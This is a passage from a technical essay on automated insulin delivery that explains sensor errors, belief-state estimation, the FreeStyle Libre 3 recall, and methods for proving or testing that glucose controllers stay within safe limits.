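Here *d* is the disturbance, *o* describes what the sensor measures, and *η* is the sensor's error at the sampling time *t_k*. The controller has no access to *x*, so it has to calculate *u* from past readings and inputs. If those readings and inputs do not determine the part of the state that matters for the next action, the system is partially observable.

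In the Bergman model, for example, glucose readings can stay flat at the resting level of 120 mg/dL both when the person has an empty stomach and no extra insulin, and when a meal is adding 1.2 mg/dL a minute and insulin is removing the same amount. In the second case, with the values used earlier for this model, glucose starts to fall towards 80 mg/dL as soon as the gut has absorbed the meal.

A controller that cannot know the state can still calculate how probable each possible state is. The standard framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of a set of hidden states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each reading in each state, and a reward or cost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned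 Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, write the belief state as

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid H_t)$$

where *H_t* is the history of all readings, actions and outcomes so far. After an action *a* and a new reading *y*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{P(y \mid s')\,\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\,b_t(s)}{P(y \mid H_t, a)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, and the factor in front of it raises the probability of states that fit the new reading. The belief state contains everything in the history that is useful for choosing the next action, so an ideal controller could discard the rest.

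To calculate the belief state, the software needs an accurate model of both the body and the sensor, and Liu and colleagues note that such models are often unavailable. They also object to the computing time, but in their simulations the belief-based controller took 62 milliseconds per decision and had to decide only once every three minutes. A pump's processor is slower than a research computer, but the lack of an accurate model looks like the bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues instead propose a learned controller that predicts the near-term risk of each dose from recent history, without calculating a belief state.

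### What an insulin device cannot measure

Outside a laboratory, nobody can measure how much food is still in the gut. The user's entry gives the size of the meal at best, and the speed of digestion varies from meal to meal. If 20 g of a 60 g meal remains, it will raise the reference adult's glucose by another 100 mg/dL, but the current glucose reading can be the same as if nothing remained.

The device does not measure insulin in the blood either, so a wrong curve for insulin on board leads to a wrong dose. If insulin lasts five hours in this person instead of the assumed four, a 6-unit dose leaves 3.6 units after two hours rather than 3. The next correction dose will then be 0.6 units too large and will lower glucose by an extra 30 mg/dL. *A micro-bioimpedance meter for monitoring insulin bioavailability in personalized diabetes therapy* proposes an instrument to measure absorption. It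 notes that dosing calculations fix the duration of insulin action and the insulin sensitivity factor at set-up, although both can vary considerably with absorption.

The sensors also do not show current insulin sensitivity. A device can estimate it from how far glucose falls after a dose, but that takes hours, and sensitivity may have changed by then. The fall also depends on how much insulin reached the blood. In the Bergman model, sensitivity and extra insulin appear only as a product, so glucose readings alone cannot separate them. If 2 units lower glucose by 130 mg/dL instead of the expected 100, each unit may now work 30 per cent better, in which case the next dose should be smaller. It is also possible that 30 per cent more insulin reached the blood than the software assumed, which calls for no change in later doses.

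The pump's record shows how much insulin the pump pushed out, which may differ from the amount that reached the tissue because the tube can leak or the site under the skin can stop absorbing. Bequette and colleagues note that pumps monitor the back-pressure in the tube but that many such failures set off no alarm. In *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017) looked for these failures in the glucose and insulin data instead. Their method found 71.8 per cent of them but raised 0.28 false alarms a day, or almost one for every three-day infusion set. They had little evidence that it works in a closed loop, where the controller's own adjustments change the pattern.

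### Errors in the glucose reading

The device measures only glucose, and its readings contain several kinds of error. Shmarov and colleagues assume that sensor errors are independent of each other, average zero and follow a bell curve, and that readings arrive without delay. These assumptions make the mathematics manageable, but a CGM does not satisfy them.

Part of the delay comes from the time glucose takes to pass from the blood into the fluid around the cells. The sensor's membranes, its chemical reaction and the software that smooths the signal add more delay. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring into the future* gives 8 to 10 minutes as the usual estimate when glucose is steady, with published values of up to 45 minutes. *Measurement delay associated with the Guardian® RT continuous glucose monitoring system* (Wei, Lunn and colleagues, 2010) reports a median delay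 of 15.8 minutes in 12 children and adolescents with an older sensor.

Suppose glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the delay is 10 minutes. When the true level is 65 mg/dL, the sensor shows the level of ten minutes earlier:

65 + 2 × 10 = 85 mg/dL.

The person already has hypoglycemia, while the display shows a normal value. An alarm set at 70 would sound when glucose had reached 50.

Software can correct for the delay by extending the recent trend, but this magnifies noise. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL, and the software extends a line through the last two readings, taken five minutes apart, to ten minutes past the latest one, the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of 18 mg/dL. Smoothing over more readings reduces the noise but brings back some of the delay. The correction also fails when the trend changes. After the user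 eats sugar, blood glucose can already be rising while the readings still fall, so the user may eat more than they need.

The usual measure of sensor accuracy is the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average gap between sensor and blood readings as a percentage of the blood reading. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems*, a study of two Libre models, the MARD was 10.8 per cent overall but 13.9 per cent below 70 mg/dL, where errors matter most. That is an average error of 9 mg/dL at a true level of 65 mg/dL, although only 65 pairs of readings came from this range. The MARD was also higher on the sensors' first day (13.6 per cent) than on later days (10.4 per cent).

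A sensor can have a low MARD even if its errors do not cancel out. One that always reads 10 per cent low has the same MARD as one that reads 10 per cent low half the time and 10 per cent high the other half. In the study of the two Libre models, readings were too high about as often as too low, but *Accuracy of a novel calibratable real-time continuous glucose monitoring device* found a median error of −9.4 per cent for the Libre sensor, with a range of 60 per cent between individual sensors. A device that adds calibration to the same sensor reduced the median error to −0.5 per cent and the range to 27 per cent. The two studies are compatible because a group of sensors can be right on average while individual sensors read consistently high or low.

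Such an offset can also change while the sensor is in use. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* lists breakdown of the sensor's enzyme and drift in its calibration among the causes of error. Calibrating the sensor against a finger-prick blood reading can correct drift, but Bequette and colleagues point out that these readings have errors too, for instance when users haven't washed their hands.

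Pressure on the sensor causes a more abrupt error. When someone sleeps on the sensor, blood flow around it falls and the reading drops, although blood glucose has not changed. *Challenges of Wearable Biosensors and Ways to Overcome Them* describes a 2013 experiment in which sensors deviated by more than 25 mg/dL from the median when people lay on them. According to Bequette and colleagues, ten minutes of pressure can be enough, and the reading rises steeply once the person rolls over. The controller may stop insulin because of the false low, then respond to the recovery as if it were a meal and give too much. An algorithm that flags implausibly fast falls detected 88 per cent of these events in 1,125 nights of outpatient trials.

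*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle in Pediatric Hybrid Closed-Loop* (Altnickel, 2026) describes a 10-year-old boy who was observed for 14 days while using a hybrid closed loop. False lows repeatedly led the system to reduce or stop insulin, and his glucose rose afterwards. His caregivers gave 18 manual correction doses and had to intervene on 12 of the 14 nights. The paper covers only one case and does not separate corrections that followed a false low from the rest. But the size of the effect is plausible, because if the reference adult's pump stops for two hours, 2 units of background insulin are missing and glucose ends up 100 mg/dL higher.

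Drugs can interfere with the sensor's chemistry, and the direction of the error depends on the drug and the sensor model. *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that acetaminophen (paracetamol) causes falsely high readings in several older sensors, while the Dexcom G6 has a layer that blocks the drug at doses of up to 1,000 mg every six hours. On the Libre, aspirin causes falsely low readings and vitamin C can cause falsely high ones. Falsely high readings are especially dangerous in a closed loop because the device responds by delivering insulin.

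### Combining a prediction with a reading

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is the standard tool for estimating a hidden state from noisy readings. It assumes a linear model and errors that follow bell curves. Under those assumptions the belief state is also a bell curve, so for a single quantity the filter only has to track an estimate and its standard deviation.

Suppose the model predicts a glucose of 100 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 20, and the sensor then reads 70 with a standard deviation of 10. The filter first calculates the gain, which is the weight it puts on the reading. With *P* for the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction and *R* for that of the sensor,

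$$K = \frac{P}{P + R} = \frac{400}{400 + 100} = 0.8$$

It then moves the prediction 80 per cent of the way to the reading:

$$100 + 0.8 \times (70 - 100) = 76 \text{ mg/dL}$$

The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 400 = 80, so the standard deviation is about 9. This is smaller than the standard deviation of either the prediction or the reading, because the filter combines two independent sources.

The same update can also adjust quantities that no sensor measures. Suppose the filter estimates insulin sensitivity at 50 mg/dL per unit, with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of −0.5 between sensitivity and predicted glucose. The gain for sensitivity is then (−0.5 × 10 × 20) ÷ 500 = −0.2. The reading was 30 below the prediction, so the sensitivity estimate rises by 6, to 56 mg/dL per unit. This adjustment is useful if insulin really was working better than expected. But if the reading was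 low because the person was lying on the sensor, the new estimate is wrong, and the next correction doses will be about a tenth too small.

### When the sensor is always wrong in the same direction

The filter handles random errors well because they tend to cancel over many readings, but a constant offset does not. Suppose the true glucose stays at 100 mg/dL while the sensor always reads 70, and the filter assumes independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. For simplicity, its model also assumes that glucose does not change between readings.

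| Readings so far | Estimate (mg/dL) | Standard deviation the filter reports | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 8.9 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 5.5 | 27.7 |
| 12 (one hour) | 70.6 | 2.9 | 29.4 |

After an hour the estimate is 29 mg/dL too low, an error ten times the standard deviation the filter reports. More data have made the estimate worse and its reported uncertainty smaller. A practical filter allows for some random change in glucose at each step. If that change has a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL, the reported uncertainty levels off at about 6 mg/dL instead of shrinking towards zero, but the estimate still approaches 70 mg/dL.

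A common check on a filter compares each new reading with the prediction, but it helps little here. The first reading is 30 below the prediction, which is not unusual because it is only 1.3 standard deviations when the uncertainty of both is included. After that, the filter predicts values close to 70 and the sensor reports them, so the two agree more and more closely.

An engineer might add the offset to the state and let the filter estimate it. The observability test shows why this may fail. Let the state consist of glucose *G*, the resting level *G_b*, which changes with illness and time of day, and a constant sensor offset *c*. With no food and no extra insulin, the equations are

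$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -S_G\,(G - G_b), \qquad y = G + c$$

and the matrix is

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ -S_G & S_G & 0 \\ S_G^2 & -S_G^2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row is the middle row multiplied by −*S_G*, so only two of the three rows are independent. A person resting at 100 mg/dL with a sensor that reads 30 mg/dL too low will always produce the same readings as a person resting at 70 mg/dL with a perfect sensor. In theory, a dose of insulin could distinguish these cases, because its effect in the Bergman model is proportional to true glucose. But the device would also need a value for insulin sensitivity, which the sensor does not measure either.

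A fingerstick test solves the problem because it measures *G* directly and adds the row (1, 0, 0), which makes three of the rows independent. The test takes a minute, but many users have stopped doing it because newer sensors don't routinely require it.

### One set of readings, three causes

Suppose the reference adult's readings climb from 110 to 250 mg/dL over an hour and a half, with no meal announced. The target is 110, so the correction dose is (250 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.8 units. Whether that dose is appropriate depends on why the readings rose.

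| Cause | True glucose | What should happen | What 2.8 units from the pump do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced meal | 250 | more insulin | bring glucose down, though late |
| Failed infusion site | 250 | ketone test, injected insulin, new infusion set | little or nothing, because the insulin does not reach the blood |
| Sensor error | 110 | fingerstick, no insulin | lower glucose by up to 140 mg/dL, which is life-threatening |

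A failed infusion site can continue to cause harm after the user replaces it, because the software counts the 2.8 units as delivered. If the user changes the infusion set an hour later, the straight-line rule still shows 2.1 units on board, and the device subtracts them from the next correction. That dose will leave glucose about 105 mg/dL higher than intended.

A belief state lets the device weigh the causes instead of picking one. The following probabilities are invented for illustration. At first, an unannounced meal has a probability of 90 per cent, a failed site 8 per cent and a sensor error 2 per cent. The device gives a cautious correction, and an hour and a half later the readings have not fallen. Suppose this happens after 20 per cent of unannounced meals, but in 90 per cent of cases with a failed site or a faulty sensor. Bayes' rule then gives

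$$P(\text{failed site}) = \frac{0.08 \times 0.9}{0.90 \times 0.2 + 0.08 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times 0.9} \approx 27\%$$

The probability of a meal falls to 67 per cent, and the probability of a sensor error rises to 7 per cent. A meal is still the most likely explanation, so a controller that acted only on the most likely cause would give more insulin. The extra insulin would be useless in about a quarter of such cases and dangerous in one out of fifteen.

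In POMDP theory, an action can be worth taking just for the information it provides, and here the best next step is probably a fingerstick and a ketone test. A fingerstick near 110 would suggest a sensor fault. If it were near 250 and ketones were raised, the more likely cause would be a problem at the infusion site, since a recent meal alone does not raise ketones. The device cannot do either test, so it can only prompt the user, who may be asleep or may have learned to ignore its alerts.

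### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

In November 2025 Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings over an extended period. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half had already been used or had expired. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* classifies the recall as Class I, the most serious category. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths "associated with this issue".

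Dividing 860 by 3 million does not give the risk per sensor, because the 3 million sensors are those in the United States, while the injury reports come from all over the world. In its November announcement, Abbott counted 736 severe events, 57 of them in the United States, and none of the seven deaths occurred there. The notice also covers every sensor from the production line, and only some of them may have been faulty. The FDA gave the same total as of November 14, so the count rose by 124 to 860 in less than eight weeks. Publicity may have prompted people to report older injuries, so the rise does not show that injuries became more frequent.

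When a report of an injury or death is "associated with" a sensor fault, someone has linked the harm to a sensor that might have had that fault. This does not prove that the sensor was faulty, that its reading was wrong at the time, or that a wrong reading caused the harm. People with diabetes can have dangerously high or low blood sugar even when their sensors work correctly. To determine the cause, an investigator would need a blood reading from the same time, the sensor's data, and a record of what the person ate and injected.

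Such counts can also be too low. Patient Safety Learning, relaying an NBC News report, describes a California man whose death is not in Abbott's count, although his sensor came from a recalled lot. His son had given him fast-acting carbohydrates to raise his blood sugar. According to the family's lawsuit, as summarised by their lawyers at McCune Law Group, the sensor showed 68 mg/dL when his blood glucose was 551. These are one side's allegations in a court case, but they illustrate why a false low is hard to recognise. A reading of 68 is ordinary in mild hypoglycemia, and sugar is the correct treatment for it.

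The recall is stronger evidence about sensors than about closed loops. Many people who wear a Libre 3 dose by hand, and the danger the FDA describes comes from their decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. Neither the FDA nor Abbott says how many of the injured people had a sensor that controlled a pump. In an AID system, the same fault would lead the software to withhold insulin automatically, which over several hours could cause diabetic ketoacidosis.

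A sensor that reads too high would harm an AID user faster. In July 2024 Abbott issued a correction for a small number of Libre 3 sensors that could do this, according to Healio's *Voluntary medical device correction issued for small subset of FreeStyle Libre 3* (2024). If such a sensor showed 200 mg/dL when the reference adult was at the target of 110, a full correction dose would be 1.8 units, enough to lower glucose to about 20 mg/dL.

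In its 2025 recall, Abbott advised patients to use a blood glucose meter whenever sensor readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. Vandhna Sharma, an endocrinologist interviewed by WTOP (2026), wants patients to confirm every low reading with a fingerstick. Symptoms can serve as a second check on the sensor, but not everyone notices them reliably. The boy in Altnickel's report had moved to a closed loop partly because he no longer noticed his lows well, and users notice very little while asleep.

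## Proving a controller safe

Users can't check every dose with a fingerstick, so researchers have tried to prove in advance that a controller will keep glucose within safe limits. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many meals and bodies, whereas a simulation or trial covers only the cases tested.

A safety proof starts from a model of the body and the device, a requirement such as keeping glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and assumptions about disturbances, for example the fastest rate at which food can add glucose. It shows that the system meets the requirement whenever the model and the assumptions are correct.

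### Reachable sets, invariant sets and barrier functions

One equation is enough to show the main methods. Take the glucose equation of the Bergman model, with a resting level of 120 mg/dL and no food:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -0.02\,(G - 120) - X\,G$$

Here *X* is the strength of insulin's effect. For now, let the controller set *X* directly, anywhere between 0 and 0.01 per minute.

Reachability analysis calculates every state the system can reach. *Traffic Abstractions of Nonlinear Homogeneous Event-Triggered Control Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. The reachable set at time *t* contains every state the system can be in at that moment, given its possible starting states, and the flowpipe is the union of these sets over a period. The system is safe for that period if the flowpipe does not touch the unsafe set. Suppose glucose starts between 100 and 140 mg/dL. The lowest path has *X*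 = 0.01 throughout and approaches 80, and the highest has *X* = 0 throughout and approaches 120. After half an hour glucose is between 88 and 131, and it never falls below 80.

Such a shortcut rarely works for larger models, so software calculates a bigger set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If this over-approximation stays clear of the unsafe set, so does the real system. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive. For example, a crude program might advance in five-minute steps and bound each term of the equation separately. In the first step, it takes the drop that would occur at a glucose of 140 and subtracts it from a glucose of 100, which gives a lower limit of 91 instead of the true 97. After four steps the lower limit is 62, so the program can't rule out hypoglycemia, although the real minimum is 80.

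Good tools compute much tighter bounds, but their errors also accumulate. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) reports tests of Flow\*, an established reachability tool. On one model, Flow\*'s errors grew too large before it had covered the required period, and it could not handle two others because their equations were too irregular.

An invariant set is a set that the system cannot leave once inside. To prove that a set is invariant, one only has to check its boundary. At 70 mg/dL the equation gives

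$$\frac{dG}{dt} = 0.02 \times 50 - 70X = 1 - 70X,$$

so glucose cannot fall any further as long as *X* is at most 1/70, or about 0.0143 per minute. This holds for an unlimited time and for every path that leads to 70.

The *X* needed to keep glucose below the upper limit depends on the meal. When the reference adult absorbs 60 g of carbohydrate over two hours, the meal adds 2.5 mg/dL a minute, and *X* has to be at least 0.0072 to stop glucose at 180. A constant *X* of 0.01 satisfies both limits. If the same person absorbs the meal in one hour, it adds 5 mg/dL a minute and *X* has to reach 0.021, which is too high when glucose is at 70. The controller then has to raise *X* as glucose climbs and lower it before glucose falls to 70. But *X* follows the insulin level with a delay, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. A realistic proof therefore has to treat *X* and the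 insulin level as separate state variables.

A barrier function turns the boundary check into a single condition. It is a function *B* of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The set is invariant if

$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -\alpha B$$

for some positive constant α. The margin *B* may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. In the example, *B* = *G* − 70 satisfies the condition with α = 0.034 if *X* is at most 1/70. Someone who starts at 120 mg/dL has a margin of 50, and after an hour at least 6 of it remains. Nobody has to solve the equation to show this. The hard part is finding a suitable *B* when the model has many states.

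### Calculating the probability of staying safe

Guaranteeing safety against every possible disturbance can force a controller to be very cautious, for example because it must allow for a user who announces a meal but never eats it. Lesser's *Stochastic Reachability for Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains an alternative, stochastic reachability, which gives the probability of failure. It is mainly used for stochastic hybrid systems, in which continuous quantities, such as glucose, and discrete modes, such as whether a pump is running or suspended, can both change at random.

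For a safe set *K* and a controller π, the probability of staying safe for *N* steps is

$$P(s_0 \in K, \ldots, s_N \in K) = E\left[\prod_{i=0}^{N} \mathbf{1}_K(s_i)\right]$$

where **1**_K is 1 if the state lies in *K* and 0 otherwise. A single violation makes the whole product zero. The best achievable probability comes from a calculation that runs backwards from the last step:

$$V_N(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s), \qquad V_n(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s)\,\max_u E\left[V_{n+1}(s') \mid s, u\right]$$

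At each step, dynamic programming picks the action *u* that gives the system the best chance of remaining safe until the end, and the resulting table of actions is the controller. The method scales badly. If each state variable can take 100 values, a model with three state variables needs a million table entries per step, and a model with 13 needs 10²⁶.

A guarantee for each step is much weaker than a guarantee for a day. Suppose the probability that glucose is outside the safe set is 0.001 at each of the 288 five-minute steps in a day. The union bound says that the probability of at least one violation is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities:

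$$P(\text{violation during the day}) \le 288 \times 0.001 = 0.288$$

The bound holds whether or not the violations are related. If they were independent, the probability of at least one violation in a day would be 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 0.25. But they cluster, because an episode of low blood sugar lasts longer than one step. If each episode lasted half an hour, it would cover six steps, and the user could expect 0.288 ÷ 6 = 0.048 episodes a day, or about one every three weeks. To guarantee a daily probability of 0.001 through the union bound, a designer would need a limit of about 0.0000035 per step.

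### Why noisy measurements make the calculation harder

The calculation above lets the controller choose its action from the true state. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, warn that this can overestimate safety when measurements are imperfect. For example, a controller that knew the true glucose level could stop insulin as soon as the level fell to 90 mg/dL, while one with a ten-minute sensor delay would stop later.

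An ordinary belief state describes only where glucose probably is now, but the requirement also concerns the past. A glucose of 100 mg/dL at breakfast is compatible with both a safe night and a severe low at three in the morning. A belief state that replaces the true state therefore also has to include the probability that the system has stayed safe so far.

Finding an exact solution then means comparing plans that specify a dose for every possible sequence of readings. If there are *M* plans for the remaining steps, adding a step gives (number of doses) × *M*^(number of readings) plans. With only two possible doses and three possible readings, the count goes from 1 to 2, 16, 8,192 and then more than a trillion in four steps, which cover 20 minutes for an insulin device.

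Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, avoid this growth by calculating plans for only a sample of belief states. Their method gives a lower bound on the safety probability, so any error makes the system look less safe than it is. They tested it on a simple temperature-control problem, assuming linear equations within each mode and noise that follows a bell curve, though noise from a CGM would not fit that curve.

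### PID controllers with a computed safety probability

Researchers applied these ideas to insulin in 2017 and 2019. In 2017, Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues published *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. They used software to choose the constants of a PID controller that would minimise the probability of an unsafe day. They used the Hovorka model for one virtual patient weighing 100 kg. The sizes of three daily meals and the times between them varied at random, but the patient's physiology was fixed and the controller received blood glucose readings without sensor noise.

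The controller had to keep glucose between 4 and 16 mmol/L (72 and 288 mg/dL) for 24 hours. That upper limit is far above the usual 180 mg/dL. The software estimated the probability of a violation by simulating randomly drawn days with a solver that keeps strict bounds on its own numerical errors. It reported a 99 per cent confidence interval for that probability.

With three meals averaging 60 g each, the probability of an unsafe day was between 0.10 and 0.11, compared with 0.87 to 0.89 on background insulin alone. With meals averaging 40, 90 and 60 g, the probability was about 0.21, even though the software had optimised the controller for those meals. Shmarov and colleagues also showed, without relying on sampling, that if a patient starts at rest, glucose stays in the range for 12 hours with any first meal up to about 88 g. On background insulin alone, the limit was 75 g.

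In 2019, Shmarov and colleagues added noise to the glucose reading, with a standard deviation of 0.25 mmol/L (4.5 mg/dL). Their new method alternates between a fast, approximate simulation, which searches for promising constants, and the strict solver, which checks the best candidate. They also tightened the requirement, so that glucose had to end the day within 4.5 mg/dL of the 110 mg/dL target as well as stay between 72 and 288 mg/dL.

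The controller had to be safe with a probability of at least 0.95. The best controller's interval ran from 0.942 to 0.992, so the method could not certify it. If the true value is at the lower end, the controller breaks the safety requirement about once every 17 days; at the upper end, about once every 125 days. These figures look better than those from 2017, but they do not show that sensor noise is harmless, because the meals were different. Both probabilities apply only to one virtual body with fixed insulin sensitivity.

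### The Glycemic Safety Tube

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) aims for a guarantee that holds for every patient within stated limits. The "tube" is the glucose range from 70 to 180 mg/dL. The controller needs no meal announcements and only one number specific to the patient, the resting glucose *G_b*.

Their model has three states: glucose, insulin's effect *X* and insulin in the blood *I*. The controller works through them in order:

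$$X_{ref} = \kappa_1 \Psi(e_G), \qquad I_{ref} = \kappa_2 \Psi(e_X), \qquad u = u_{max} \Psi(e_I)$$

The function Ψ rises from 0 to 1, and each *e* is a scaled error. The first formula sets a target for insulin's effect. This target is zero for glucose up to 125 mg/dL and reaches its maximum, κ₁, at 180 mg/dL. The second formula compares this target with the estimated effect and sets a target for insulin in the blood. The third compares the blood insulin target with the estimated level and sets the pump rate. A version of the Kalman filter supplies the estimates.

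The theorem assumes that the body's parameters lie within known limits, that food adds glucose at a rate between zero and a known maximum *D_max*, and that the estimation errors stay within three standard deviations. It also requires six inequalities. Let *r* be the largest possible gap between the target for *X* and its true value. For the 70 to 180 range, the two inequalities about glucose are then

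$$(\kappa_1 - r) \times 180 > D_{max}, \qquad S_G\,(G_b - 70) > r \times 70$$

where *S_G* takes its lowest allowed value. The other four ensure that the pump can raise insulin and its effect as fast as the targets require, and that the body clears them fast enough when the targets fall. If the system starts within its limits and all six inequalities hold, glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL forever.

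Suppose glucose reaches 180 for the first time. It cannot be falling at that moment. At 180, the target for *X* is at its maximum, so the true effect is at least κ₁ − *r*, and by the first inequality insulin removes glucose faster than any allowed meal adds it. Glucose must therefore be falling, which is a contradiction. At 70, the target is zero and at most *r* of insulin's effect remains, so the body's own return towards *G_b* outweighs it. The same argument, applied first to *I* and then to *X*, shows that the gap never exceeds *r*.

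The inequalities are hard to satisfy together. Singh and colleagues use a resting glucose of 80 mg/dL and an average *S_G* of 0.028 per minute, so the second inequality limits *r* to 0.028 × 10 ÷ 70 = 0.004. Insulin's effect fades at a rate of 0.025 per minute, and the condition for lowering it allows the target to change by less than 0.025 × 0.004 = 0.0001 per minute. If the reference adult absorbs 60 g in one hour, that adds 5 mg/dL a minute, and the first inequality requires κ₁ to exceed 5 ÷ 180, or about 0.028. The target would take more than four and a half hours to reach that value at the permitted rate. Glucose would pass 180 long before then, so the theorem does not cover this meal with these values.

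In the simulations, the controller did better than this arithmetic suggests. On the three-state model, it kept glucose in range 100 per cent of the time over three days with ten unannounced meals, even after the researchers tripled the patient's insulin sensitivity. It did the same in 300 more runs with random variations in meals, bodies or both. Singh and colleagues take the three-day result as confirmation of the theorem, but they don't list the gains and error bounds they used, so readers can't check whether the runs met the six conditions. An ordinary linear MPC controller, which has no such theorem, also kept glucose in range 100 per cent of the time in both patients, though it needed several hundred times as much computing time.

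The most informative test used a simulator with 13 states and six virtual patients. After meals of 40, 60 and 40 g, glucose was in range 93.4 per cent of the time and above 180 for the other 6.6 per cent, or about 95 minutes a day. All six patients exceeded 180, which the theorem rules out for the three-state model, but none fell below 70. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies only to the three-state model and call extending it to the larger one an open problem.

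### Which conditions a real patient could break

Exercise most clearly breaks the theorem's assumption that outside influences can add glucose but never remove it. At 70 mg/dL, the body's return towards a resting level of 80 raises glucose by at most 0.28 mg/dL a minute, or about 17 mg/dL an hour. If a walk removes glucose faster than that, glucose can leave the tube even with the pump off. It can also leave the tube if the person's resting level drifts down to 70, because the left side of the second inequality is then zero.

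In the model, insulin also goes straight from the pump into the blood. Singh and colleagues leave its slow absorption from under the skin, and the sensor's delay, to future work.

Estimation errors can also exceed their limits. If errors followed a bell curve, about 0.27 per cent would exceed three standard deviations. With 288 steps a day, each estimated quantity would breach that limit about 0.8 times a day on average. A constant sensor offset can keep the error beyond the limit for hours.

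The formula for the first target uses true glucose, and none of the six inequalities allows for sensor error. If the sensor reads 30 mg/dL too low, it shows 150 when glucose is 180. With a straight-line Ψ, the controller then requests less than half of the insulin effect that the proof relies on.

### Making the user part of the system

Users can also take insulin doses that the controller did not choose. In *Operational Safety in Human-in-the-loop Human-in-the-plant Autonomous Systems*, Banerjee, Maity and colleagues (2024) argue that safety certificates usually treat these doses as random noise, although users choose them in response to their glucose levels.

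In one example, the user eats 100 g of carbohydrate and takes 2 units of insulin. Without further doses from the user, the controller would bring glucose back to 120 mg/dL after about three hours. But after two hours the user sees a reading above 300 mg/dL and calculates a correction of (300 − 120) ÷ 20 = 9 units. The formula ignores insulin still active from earlier doses, and glucose falls below 70 mg/dL. The user eats 15 g of sugar, glucose rises above 180 mg/dL, and another correction may follow. Each step is an understandable reaction to the one before, so a model with independent random doses would rarely produce this sequence.

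Banerjee and colleagues therefore add the user's input *u_ex* to the controller's output π:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + g(x)\,\bigl(\pi(x) + u_{ex}\bigr)$$

The model of the user comes from the records of 20 people who had each used Control-IQ for 22 weeks. A Markov chain generates a sequence of small, medium and large meals. Fuzzy rules then predict the user's insulin dose from glucose, insulin on board and carbohydrate, with a typical error of 0.45 units. Flow\* calculates a set that contains all the doses these rules can produce. A neural network searches for a new controller and a function, similar to a barrier function, that is meant to certify that glucose stays in a safe set despite those doses.

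They claim that the set is invariant with probability *p* = 0.95. However, *p* also determines which user actions the certificate has to cover. A high value limits it to common actions, which makes a certificate easier to find. A certificate that leaves out unusual actions, such as entering the same meal twice, does not show that the system is safe 95 per cent of the time. Training a neural network also tests the safety condition only at sampled states, but a proof must show that it holds at every state in the set.

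In a test on five virtual patients, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3 per cent of the time with the new controller, compared with 6.8 per cent for MPC and 4.4 per cent for PID. Time in range was about the same as with MPC, at 81 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues say that theirs is the only controller to meet the safety requirements with human inputs. Glucose never fell below 54 with it, but was below 70 for about 43 minutes a day. The result suggests that a model of the user can help a controller avoid lows, but it doesn't validate the certificate.

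Lesser applied the same idea to anesthesia, using a Markov chain to model the extra doses an anesthesiologist might give by hand, but called this model of human decisions oversimplified. A person with diabetes at home is probably harder to model, because fatigue, fear of low blood sugar and trust in the device all affect what they do.

### What a proof leaves to evidence

A correct proof establishes what happens in the model under the stated assumptions, so further simulation of the same model is not needed to confirm it. Only measurements can show whether the model fits a particular person, and that fit can change overnight.

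In the one-equation example, insulin's effect could safely reach 0.0143 per minute because the resting glucose level was 120 mg/dL. If the resting level falls to 90, the same proof gives a limit of only 0.0057. A controller designed for the old limit could then cause hypoglycemia even though its proof is correct. The device might not detect the change, because its readings alone can't distinguish a lower resting level from a sensor offset.

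## Searching for failures in simulation

Falsification is an automated search for inputs that make a simulated system violate its requirement. The search runs the controller without needing to analyse its equations, so engineers can test the actual software on a larger model of the body than they could use in most proofs. When the search finds a failure, they can replay and study the specific meal, dose and series of sensor errors that produced it.

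### Writing a requirement as a formula

The software needs a requirement that it can check automatically. Engineers often write one in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. "Glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL during the day" becomes

$$\Box_{[0,\,24\,\text{h}]}\;(G \ge 70)$$

where the box means "at every moment in this interval". A diamond, ◇, means "at some moment in this interval", and there are further symbols for "and", "not" and "until".

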